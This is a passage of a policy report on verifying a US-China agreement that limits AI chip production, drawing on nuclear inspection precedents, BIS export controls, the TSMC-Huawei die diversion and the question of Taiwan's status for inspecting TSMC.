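**Random choice between identical units.** Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to install and four to take apart. If the host has rigged two of the ten, it has a one-in-nine chance of getting a rigged device installed without the inspector finding the other, and a two-in-three chance of getting caught. Rigging any other number would give it a lower chance of success. These odds assume that an inspector who takes a rigged device apart will notice the change. British and Norwegian engineers allowed for something similar by making their device modular, so the host could swap any part at the inspector's request and hand over the old one for checking.

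In joint construction, both sides design the device and watch its assembly, so neither has to work out what the other has built. The Trilateral group eventually agreed that the three parties should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together. But joint construction does not reveal what is inside a chip bought from a third company.

An inspector can check a short program and a plain circuit board much more thoroughly than an ordinary computer. The British and Norwegian team wrote its software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a separate program must translate it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but closer to what the machine runs.

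A seal shows whether somebody has opened a device since the last check, but not whether the device was trustworthy when the inspector sealed it. A capable government may also be able to copy the seal, so guards or cameras have to back it up.

**Dissection after use.** Inspectors can take a device apart after months of use and look for changes. The host will object if the device has held secrets. Britain and Norway were willing to consider releasing every module after use except the one that processed the data. Inspectors could dissect identical spares instead, but they would miss any change the host had made only to the unit in use.

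### AI verification without a trusted chip

Researchers who study AI agreements have recently taken up the same problem, mainly for data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Both sides would vet the devices. The researchers expect that states could get around these measures until engineers make substantial progress, and note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

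*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, recommends largely giving up on building complex chips that both rivals trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemicals in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have failed with anything beyond very simple chips.

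The draft proposes that each side use a processor it trusts. Both processors do the same calculation on the same data, and the system releases a result only if they agree. The host must also prevent the inspector's processor from hiding a message in its output, for example in the timing of its signals, so the host's equipment receives the output, checks it and sends it on as a fresh signal. A fiber splitter, made of two strands of glass fused together, returns a copy to the inspector's processor, which can confirm that the host changed nothing. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as the splitter.

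This is a clever way around the problem that held up the Trilateral Initiative. The aim is to use existing components and install the equipment within weeks or months, but the draft describes a proposed design, offered for criticism, rather than a working system. The design also relies on people to guard the equipment and check the wiring. It would probably be easier to apply to a chip counter than to a data center, because a counter does one simple calculation and produces very little output.

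### An X-ray station at a packaging plant

Suppose the imagined plant from earlier has an X-ray station at the exit for finished packages. The plant finishes a chip about every 16 seconds, so there is time to scan each one. The design below is an illustration, and its thresholds and error rates are assumptions.

1. A conveyor carries a package between an X-ray source and two detectors, one from each government.
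2. Each detector sends its image to a processor made by the same government, inside a shielded cabinet.
3. The processors look for two kinds of object: processor dies larger than 300 square millimeters, and HBM stacks, which cover a little over a square centimeter each.
4. If the processors agree, they add the numbers to two running totals and delete the images. If they disagree, the package goes into a sealed tray for a manual check.
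5. At the end of the month the station displays the two totals.

For the January batch of 161,500 finished chips, the display should show 323,000 processor dies and 1,292,000 memory stacks. Two numbers of that size contain about 40 bits of information, far too little to describe a chip. The inspector's processor could try to leak a secret by changing the last few digits, but the host would notice because its own processor would have a different total. A processor could also leak information by causing disagreements on purpose, so the low-trust draft sets a limit on disagreements, beyond which the two sides investigate.

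X-rays pass easily through silicon and show mainly metal, so the station would find a die mostly by the solder connections beneath it, and a memory stack by the metal columns running through its layers. The count could be wrong for several reasons.

| Problem | Likely effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies stacked on top of each other | Count too low | X-rays from several angles |
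| Processor split into dies below the size threshold | Count too low | Separate threshold for each declared model |
| Blank silicon added to stiffen the package | Count too high | Comparison with an opened sample |
| Thick metal lid, or dies joined without solder | Errors in either direction | Scan before the lid goes on; more powerful X-rays |
| Memory stacks with extra layers | Correct count, but more memory than it suggests | Declare the number of layers; check samples |
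| Slower memory instead of HBM | Processor dies counted, memory missed | Rely on the processor count |

Occasional random errors would do little harm. If the station misread one die in 10,000, its monthly total would be off by at most about 32 dies. Deliberate deception would be more serious, because the plant could test packages on a copy of the station until it found a layout the software overlooked. If it used that layout for 1% of its output, it could hide about 1,600 chips a month.

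Inspectors could look for such errors by opening packages at random and counting the dies by eye. If they opened 298 packages and the station had read all of them correctly, they could be 95% confident that it misread fewer than 1%. Opening that many good chips every month would be expensive, but the plant also produces 8,500 failed packages a month, which contain the same dies and memory. Inspectors could open mostly those, plus a few good ones in case the plant had built the failures differently. This gives chip inspectors an advantage over inspectors in the Trilateral Initiative, who could not independently measure a representative sample.

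The X-ray equipment is the part of the design most likely to work, since chipmakers already use X-rays to look for bad connections inside packages. The untested parts are the counting software, its accuracy when a host is trying to fool it, and the pairing of two rival processors. A pilot project could test the software and its accuracy against such a host on chips that anyone can buy.

A chip already on general sale may not need this much protection, since anyone who buys one can x-ray it. The two governments could perhaps share the x-ray images and avoid most of the difficulty. An information barrier would be more useful for new models and for chips that a country does not export.

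It would be even more useful for the material balance, where a device that reported only whether the totals matched would conceal the plant's yield. The device would have to hide both the wafer and scrap totals, because an inspector who knew the package count could estimate the yield from either one.

The agreement would also have to set the question in advance. If inspectors could ask whether the yield was above 50%, then above 75%, and so on, they could work it out to within one percentage point from seven answers.

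### When American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together

The United States and China have some experience of building monitoring systems together. In July 1994 the US State Department approved an exchange between the three American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, mainly the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) describes how the exchange began and ended. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, wanted broad scientific cooperation, but Washington limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material and had officials from six agencies supervise it.

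The main joint project was a system for guarding and keeping track of nuclear material, which the two sides demonstrated near Beijing in June 1998. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), China provided the building, the nuclear material and the instruments that measured it. The United States provided security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and software for measurement and accounting, but sent China no money.

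The demonstration is good evidence that the two countries can combine their equipment into one system, and it took them about four years. But it took place at a civilian research institute, the China Institute of Atomic Energy, and was meant to help China protect its own material. Neither government was relying on it to catch the other cheating, so they could skip the hardest part of authentication.

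They were getting closer to that problem. For the 1999 fiscal year they had agreed in principle to work on ways to authenticate data, and someone had proposed a workshop on sharing information about nuclear material without revealing secrets. One project had already stopped because the Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined to share seismic recordings of mining explosions, fearing they might help outsiders work out the power of its past tests.

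Espionage allegations ended the exchange before the new work got far. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about American warheads, including the submarine-launched W-88. In 1998 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating leaks of missile technology, then extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. Press coverage that March focused on Los Alamos, which fired a Taiwanese-born scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

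The Arms Control Association reported that China denied stealing any nuclear secrets. But a US government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, though it had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that scientific contacts could be valuable and recommended assessing them separately. According to Hecker, the government ignored that advice. American officials discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off all contact with the laboratories for several years.

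There is little sign that the exchange caused the leak. The informant came forward in 1995, a year before the joint workshops began, although Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories, says the exchange had strict controls from the beginning. Livermore and Hecker both had an interest in defending the exchange, but the dates support their account.

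Attempts to restart the cooperation failed over the word "beneficial". A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, asked for an official American letter saying that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The American laboratories did resume work with China's civilian nuclear institutes. They held another demonstration in 2005, helped secure radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues, and later helped China set up a nuclear security training center, which opened in 2016.

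A joint chip project would be at least as exposed to such allegations, because theft of chip secrets is common and an unrelated case could discredit the project. Civilian engineers would be a better choice than weapons laboratories to build the stations, since China's civilian institutes resumed cooperation within a few years. The two governments should also build and authenticate plenty of spare stations at the start, so that counting could continue if a spy scandal kept the engineers apart.

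## US export checks on chip plants and the diversion of TSMC dies to Huawei

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects information about chip production under US export laws, without a treaty and without giving China a similar right. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea have to follow these laws because they use American technology. US officials also visit companies in China to check what happened to American goods.

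China also has a limited legal means of monitoring foreign chip companies. Its antitrust regulators can attach conditions to foreign chip mergers, including a requirement to report every six months, according to the Congressional Research Service. But these reports cover the merger conditions and probably don't include chip counts.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's original AI chip, the Ascend 910. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. TSMC also made large numbers of dies for a later version, the 910B, which were ordered by a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo. Press reports had attributed the 910B to SMIC, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* recounts.

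In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to its customer Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the older Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, but that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

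Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. This fits SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.9 million, since the officials gave only a minimum. SemiAnalysis estimates that the wafers cost about $500 million, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei received enough for 1 million to 1.45 million chips, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2025 output.

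TSMC must have known how many wafers it sold to Sophgo. Its records apparently lacked a true account of what the chip was and who would end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how a customer can mislead a foundry, though it does not say which explanation fits Sophgo:

- A contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design file. Even a foundry that reads the file may struggle to tell how powerful the chip will be.
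- If another firm does the packaging, the foundry does not see the final product.
- The official warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit.

A sealed counter at TSMC's exit would not have revealed the diversion, because TSMC's count of dies was probably correct. If both governments had been declaring production at the time, TSMC would have listed the dies as ordinary chips for Sophgo, and China could truthfully have left them out of SMIC's output. The discrepancy would have appeared only at the packaging plants, where inspectors would have counted perhaps a million more AI chips than could have been made with SMIC's dies. Verifying a declaration therefore requires inspectors to examine a sample of wafers at the fab and count finished packages at the packaging plant.

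### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025 BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule so that foundries would no longer have to take a customer's word. It works like this:

1. **Presumption.** The rule treats every logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a newer one, as a restricted AI chip until somebody shows otherwise. Without such evidence, the foundry or packaging firm must follow the export rules for AI chips, which at the time meant a worldwide license requirement.
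2. **Vetted designers.** The foundry can rely on the designer's own description if the designer is on an approved list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Other designers based in Taiwan or a close American ally can temporarily count as "authorized" if they agree to supply information. Designers with headquarters in China cannot qualify.
3. **Transistor count.** For any other designer, the firm that packages the chip must attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Only the foundry itself, packaging outside China, or an approved packaging company can give this attestation. BIS initially approved 24 companies, none of them Chinese.
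4. **Reports.** Every quarter, the foundry tells BIS which AI chips it sold for authorized designers, with product names and quantities. It also submits a form on each designer's background. Approved designers are exempt from these reports.

The transistor count is a good test because a foundry can estimate it without reading the design. BIS multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. At 90 million per square millimeter, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometer process, a phone die of 137 square millimeters would have about 12 billion transistors. The 910C's die, at 665 square millimeters, would have about 60 billion. A designer couldn't get under the limit by splitting a processor into small dies, since the count covers the whole package. A treaty could use the same test to define an AI chip, and the definition would also cover Huawei's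 chips with slower memory.

The rule relies on approved packaging firms to make honest attestations and on BIS to notice false ones. BIS chose these firms by reviewing public sources and other information the government had. CSIS doubts that BIS has enough capacity to enforce the rule.

The rule's legal status has also been uncertain. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce a companion rule on worldwide AI chip sales. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, its chair, John Moolenaar, warned that foundries could take the announcement as permission to export unpackaged dies to unvetted designers outside China, and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier considered the foundry rule still in effect in mid-2026 (*BIS Export Controls*, 2026). BIS has also extended the deadline for designers to apply for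 approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026 (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

On November 19 BIS tightened the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the change narrows the ways to clear a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the change sharply cuts back the route through approved packaging firms, to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in third countries. Because the presumption is broad enough to catch disguised AI chips, it also covers many ordinary ones. Within days of the change, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

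The rule would be a poor substitute for a treaty declaration, even on the American side.

| | Foundry rule | Treaty declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports to whom | Foundries to the US government | Each government to the other |
| Quantities | AI chips for authorized designers | All AI dies and packages |
| Nvidia, AMD and other approved designers | Exempt from quarterly reports | Included |
| Failed dies and stocks | Not in the reports | Needed for the material balance |
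| Chinese foundries | Outside the rule's practical reach | Included |
| How somebody checks it | Attestations and customer vetting | Counters, samples and inspectors |

Because of the exemption, the quarterly reports leave out most of the AI chips that TSMC makes. This omission is reasonable if the goal is to catch front companies, since Nvidia is unlikely to be one, but a treaty would need Nvidia's numbers most. BIS says it can impose reporting on an approved designer that raises security concerns. If Washington required reports from all approved designers, it would have much of the data for its own declaration, but China would see that data only if Washington chose to share it.

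### American officials at Chinese companies

American officials began checking exported goods in China after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998 and had completed 100 checks by 2000, according to the Commerce Department. The congressional audit office (GAO 2004) describes a post-shipment verification as a visit by US officials to a foreign company to confirm where an item is and how the company uses it.

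The two governments had long disagreed about arranging end-use visits. In April 2004 they signed the End-Use Visit Understanding, which set out how the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce would cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the agreement to increase American exports of controlled goods to China, so Beijing had something to gain. That October, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said the visits were running on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (USINFO, 2004).

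The arrangement required the ministry to help with visits but also let it block them. Checks need Chinese approval. A 2023 House report said this requirement severely hindered monitoring, according to the legal summary *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-At-All-Costs Approach to Preventing PRC Access*. The South China Morning Post reports that before late 2022, China often refused or postponed American officials' visits, citing Covid rules or conflicting schedules. By late 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years.

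In October 2022 BIS introduced a two-step penalty for companies whose export checks are delayed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. If the host government's inaction blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After a further 60 days without cooperation, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, the main trade blacklist.

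The change in Unverified List policy worked quickly. BIS completed more than 130 end-use checks in China in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the ministry had become "more forthcoming" but that he had seen such changes of attitude before (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). The improvement may have lasted, since BIS's enforcement chief had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays as of a February 2026 hearing, the Lokmat Times reports.

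The United States has had trouble keeping up with its own checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that officials had selected in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. The annual number rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174. The earlier figures are consistent with the two-year gap because they include Hong Kong and count selections rather than completed visits.

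The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in the agency's system. Staff had not carried out 23 of them. They had carried out most of the other 76 but left the paperwork unfinished, half of it for more than a year. As a result, staff had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to a watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The auditors blamed the failures on weak oversight and quality control, which a BIS supervisor attributed partly to software that could not send reminders. A treaty body handling daily counts from dozens of plants could easily fall behind in the same way and leave discrepancies unreviewed.

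The 642 checks covered about one in 14,600 export shipments. This ratio makes the checks look weaker than they are, because many exports are harmless and staff choose the risky ones to check. But because the selection isn't random, the results can't be used to estimate how much equipment or how many chips were diverted. The checks also verify purchases rather than production, so an officer can confirm that an American machine is in the right room but not how many wafers it has processed.

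A member of Congress said at the February hearing that BIS had only 11 officers making such checks abroad. By comparison, the United States could keep 30 people at the Votkinsk missile plant alone.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

BIS created the Validated End-User program in June 2007, as the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* explains. The program let suppliers ship listed goods to a few plants in China without a license for each sale. The company that owned the plant first needed approval from a committee of American agencies, which reviewed its record. Participants also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

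In 2023 the Biden administration expanded a program to let the foreign chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC bring most American tools and materials into their Chinese plants without individual licenses, a privilege that American-owned fabs in China did not have. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of this arrangement in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), giving the companies 120 days to obtain ordinary licenses. BIS said it intended to grant licenses to keep existing fabs running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

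Licensing probably gives Washington a more detailed record of the tools that enter these plants. It doesn't show how many wafers the plants finish, although a declared capacity and a list of machines would help inspectors spot an implausible figure. The policy also gives the owners a reason to be wary of declaring production. If SK Hynix reported higher DRAM output at Wuxi, American officials might ask whether it had expanded the plant without permission, even if the increase came from better yields.

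### When inspectors are also enforcement officers

The 2022 policy shows that Beijing will admit American officials when the penalty for refusing is severe enough. But BIS could not use the same threat to get inspectors into SMIC's most advanced fabs, because it has already blacklisted SMIC. A company that has lost access to American goods has little to lose by refusing inspectors, and it receives no new American shipments for them to check.

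Chinese companies also have good reason to see these visits as part of the sanctions system. A blocked check can put a company on the Entity List, while an unsatisfactory one can put it on a watch list or start an investigation. Officials visiting under a compute agreement would have to persuade the same ministry that their findings would not have similar consequences. Keeping BIS officers off the treaty teams would help.

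Sanctions have also reduced Washington's informal visibility into Chinese chip production. McGuire says restrictions on servicing led American toolmakers to end all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese suppliers still have engineers at some of these fabs, including SMIC and Huawei sites. Those engineers are there to maintain machines, and their employers would be unlikely to risk the business by reporting on production.

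The early visits under the 2004 understanding are a more hopeful precedent, because China accepted them as part of a deal that promised more trade. A compute agreement would also need to offer Chinese fabs some benefit for admitting inspectors. The obvious benefit is access to chipmaking tools, which American export controls are meant to deny them.

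## Taiwan's status and the inspection of TSMC

TSMC's plants in Taiwan make nearly all of the US side's processor dies, so Beijing would learn very little from a compute agreement that left them out. But neither Washington nor Beijing recognizes Taiwan as a state, and the government in Taipei would want a say in who enters its most valuable factories. Assigning each plant to the state where it is located works for Korean fabs in China, but applying that rule in Taiwan would force Washington and Beijing to specify in writing which state the plants are in.

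### Three positions

China's government regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and objects to official dealings that suggest otherwise. Resolution 2758 gave China's UN seat to the People's Republic and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, from the UN and all its related organizations (United Nations, 1971). Beijing says that the UN consists of sovereign states and that a province "has no right to participate in it" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2021).

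By the same logic, Taiwan could not sign a compute agreement, sit on its technical body or exchange declarations with Beijing as an equal. Chinese negotiators might even argue that TSMC's plants belong on China's own list. But Beijing has a strong practical interest in having those plants inspected.

Taipei disputes Beijing's reading of Resolution 2758. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Resolution 2758 and the Fallacy of Beijing's UN "One China" Principle* (2021) quotes Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister, as saying that the text contains no Chinese claim to Taiwan and does not let Beijing represent Taiwan in the UN system. If the United States and China settled the terms for TSMC's plants between themselves, they would come close to letting Beijing represent Taiwan. Taipei would find Chinese inspectors even harder to accept, because Beijing has never ruled out taking the island by force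 and a team inside a fab could learn where its power, water and gases come from.

Taiwanese law would also hinder inspections. Since 2022 the National Security Act has made it a crime to pass "national core key technologies" to China or another foreign power, with sentences of up to 12 years. The government's list of these technologies includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometers and below and some kinds of advanced packaging, so it covers TSMC's AI chip lines. A monthly die count is probably not protected, but an engineer who explained a process step to a foreign inspector could be committing a crime. Taiwan's legislature would probably have to write an exception into the law.

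In October 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree to split chip production evenly with the United States, as Washington had proposed. That dispute, like Taipei's refusal to relocate the industry, was about factories rather than inspectors, but it suggests that Taipei would bargain hard over inspections.

Washington has a lot of leverage over Taiwan but no jurisdiction there. TSMC already follows US export rules because it uses American technology, and Taiwan relies on American arms. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taipei since 1979 and deals with it under the Taiwan Relations Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* reproduces the act alongside the Six Assurances, which the Reagan administration gave Taipei in 1982. One of them was that Washington would not pressure Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. Pressing TSMC to admit Chinese inspectors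 might not strictly break that assurance, but Taipei would surely cite it.

### How nuclear inspections survived 1971

The IAEA has faced a similar problem in Taiwan for more than fifty years. American inspectors came first, under a 1955 agreement that limited US-supplied nuclear equipment and material to peaceful uses. In 1964 the two governments agreed with the IAEA that its inspectors would take over. The three signed a replacement agreement on December 6, 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. Later that month, the IAEA's board recognized Beijing as the government of China.

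The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out how the three-way arrangement works:

- The IAEA keeps a list of the reactors, equipment and material that it inspects in Taiwan. Taiwan promises not to use anything on the list for military purposes.
- The two governments normally report a transfer within two weeks of its arrival.
- While an item is on the list, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the IAEA's board finds that its inspectors can't do the job, the item comes off the list. The American right then revives, and the IAEA can share what it knows with Washington.
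- The IAEA sends both governments a copy of the list every year.
- Any of the three can leave on six months' notice, but inspections of fissile material produced in Taiwan continue until the IAEA releases it.

The UN vote put this agreement in doubt. Romania had proposed the IAEA board's resolution in favor of Beijing. In March 1972 the IAEA's lawyers held that agreements signed before the resolution stayed valid unless the board decided otherwise, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972). The embassy thought the IAEA had delayed publishing the text until after a board meeting to avoid a debate. A month later, Aninoiu (1972), a diplomat at the embassy, wrote that the IAEA was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details.

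The IAEA sent an American inspector to Taiwan for three days that October at the request of Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor. According to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972), a Canadian diplomat said his government would explain to Beijing that inspections protected China as well. In a November telegram published by the History and Public Policy Program, the Romanian embassy called the inspection a violation of the resolution. It advised against raising the matter with the board yet, because Beijing seemed uninterested in the IAEA, but suggested warning the agency that Romania would do so if the inspections continued.

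The October inspection went ahead partly because neither the IAEA's board nor its General Conference had voted to cancel the agreements. Inspections continued after China joined the IAEA in 1984, which is stronger evidence that Beijing can tolerate such inspections.

Careful wording has helped the IAEA avoid taking a position on Taiwan's status. Its annual report for 1971–72, which the United Nations circulated as *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972), lists the agreement under "China, Republic of/USA", with a footnote disclaiming any opinion on legal status. Another table in the report lists Taiwan's reactors under "China". The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with inspection agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote, with a similar disclaimer.

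The United States avoids the question of Taiwan's status by using unofficial bodies. Its current nuclear agreement with Taiwan is between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which do the work of embassies. It took effect in June 2014, according to *Taiwan-U.S*, a page from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. President Obama's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014), refers to "the authorities on Taiwan". The agreement bans sensitive nuclear facilities in the territory of "the authorities represented by" the Taipei office.

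Washington and Beijing still disagree about the legal effect of Taiwan's ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Obama's message, the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name, ratified the treaty in 1970, and Washington regards Taiwan as bound by it. Beijing declared in 1972 that Taipei's signatures on treaties in China's name were void, a position recorded in a 1977 United Nations note. Inspectors could keep working because their access did not depend on settling this disagreement.

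Taiwan has also accepted new duties without signing a new treaty. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*, it agreed to stricter inspection measures in 1998 by exchanging letters with the IAEA, earlier than most IAEA members did. Since 1995 it has kept a nuclear expert at its office in Vienna to work with the agency.

### Taiwan's secret weapons program

Taiwan worked on a nuclear bomb despite these inspections. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a two-decade effort centered on the Canadian research reactor, which the IAEA was inspecting. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

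In *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, Burr (2007) uses declassified documents to show that the United States did the most to end Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. In 1976 the head of the IAEA's inspection division found signs of possible secret reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up reprocessing. In 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activities at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and in 1978 American visitors saw signs of secret uranium enrichment.

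Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he made new commitments each time. He even offered to host American scientists permanently at Taiwan's expense. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, preferred periodic visits, partly because the presence of resident experts might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA.

Some of the work continued after Chiang's promises. In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and an informant, to the United States, according to ABC 17 News. American officials then found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. The hot cell violated earlier understandings, though Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that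 Taiwan had also stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium.

IAEA inspectors helped raise the alarm about Taiwan's nuclear weapons program, but closing it took an informant and pressure from the United States, Taiwan's protector. China benefited without sending anyone to Taiwan, because Washington did not want a Taiwanese bomb either. Burr adds that such a bomb would have disrupted American efforts to build a relationship with Beijing.

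If TSMC secretly made 100,000 extra AI chips, the most likely customers would be American companies or the US government, so Beijing could not expect the CIA to report the extra production.

### Could Taiwan declare itself bound?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, takes the nuclear arrangement as its model. Its notes suggest that Taiwan, without joining the agreement, declare that it is bound by the agreement's principles and open to routine inspections, challenge inspections or both. A formal arrangement like the three-way nuclear agreement could support the declaration.

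This would let Taiwan take on the duties without Beijing having to sign a treaty alongside it, and the inspecting body could copy the IAEA's footnotes about Taiwan's status. But the comparison with the IAEA is weaker in several other ways.

A compute agreement would be harder to justify legally than the IAEA's inspections were in 1972. The agency's lawyers could argue then that it was only carrying out existing agreements, which Taipei had signed before the board recognized Beijing. A compute agreement would have no older commitments to continue. The 1998 letters and the 2014 agreement show that Taiwan can still make new ones, so it seems good drafting could overcome this obstacle.

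Beijing's power over the inspectors would be a bigger problem. China was not a member of the IAEA when the agency resumed its work in Taiwan. Under MIRI's draft, Beijing could use its veto over monitoring arrangements to keep TSMC's AI lines in Taiwan closed, and Taipei would have no vote. Any Taiwanese government would have trouble accepting that, however tactfully the agreement was worded.

Taiwan's chip industry also gives it much more bargaining power than its nuclear program did. The nuclear program relied on foreign suppliers, above all the United States, and in 1973 American officials warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk unless Taiwan removed any doubt about its intentions. Taiwan could do little harm to the United States by refusing. TSMC needs American technology too, but if Washington cut it off, the supply of Nvidia's chips would run out within months. Many people in Taiwan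 also see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection against a Chinese attack. An agreement that capped AI chip production would remove some of that dependence, and Taipei would want something substantial in return.

Burr notes that Taiwan's leaders in the 1970s ran an authoritarian state and could make nuclear decisions without regard to public opinion. Today an elected government would have to defend foreign inspections at TSMC to voters and an often hostile opposition.

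### Six options for TSMC

The table compares six ways to check TSMC's output. The refusals are inferences from each government's wider position.

| Option | What China could verify | Beijing would refuse | Taipei would refuse | Washington would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese declarations alone | Whether totals fit public accounts | Totals that nobody had checked; a filing that treats Taiwan as a state | Rules written without it | Little |
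| American inspectors | Nothing independently | To rely on its rival's word | Inspectors who might help American chipmakers | Little |
| Neutral inspectors | Dies, packages and scrap, with enough access | A body that treats Taiwan as a state | Chinese nationals; a Chinese veto over its plants | Inspectors who might pass secrets to China |
| Sealed counters, no visitors | Totals at the counted exits | Devices that nobody checks after installation | Chinese electronics that could send data out | Chinese electronics that could record American designs |
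| Counting on arrival in the United States | Chips that arrive by declared routes | To ignore chips sent elsewhere | Little | Chinese inspectors at every port |
| Chinese inspectors in Arizona only | Wafers at one working fab | To accept this in place of Taiwan | Access to TSMC's process secrets | One-sided access, with none for Americans in China |

TSMC could declare its own production totals as a company, so Beijing wouldn't have to receive them from a government it doesn't recognize. A false total would have to fit TSMC's audited accounts and those of its customers, which would make a very large lie difficult. But public accounts can't rule out an error of a few percent in TSMC's total, which could exceed Huawei's entire output.

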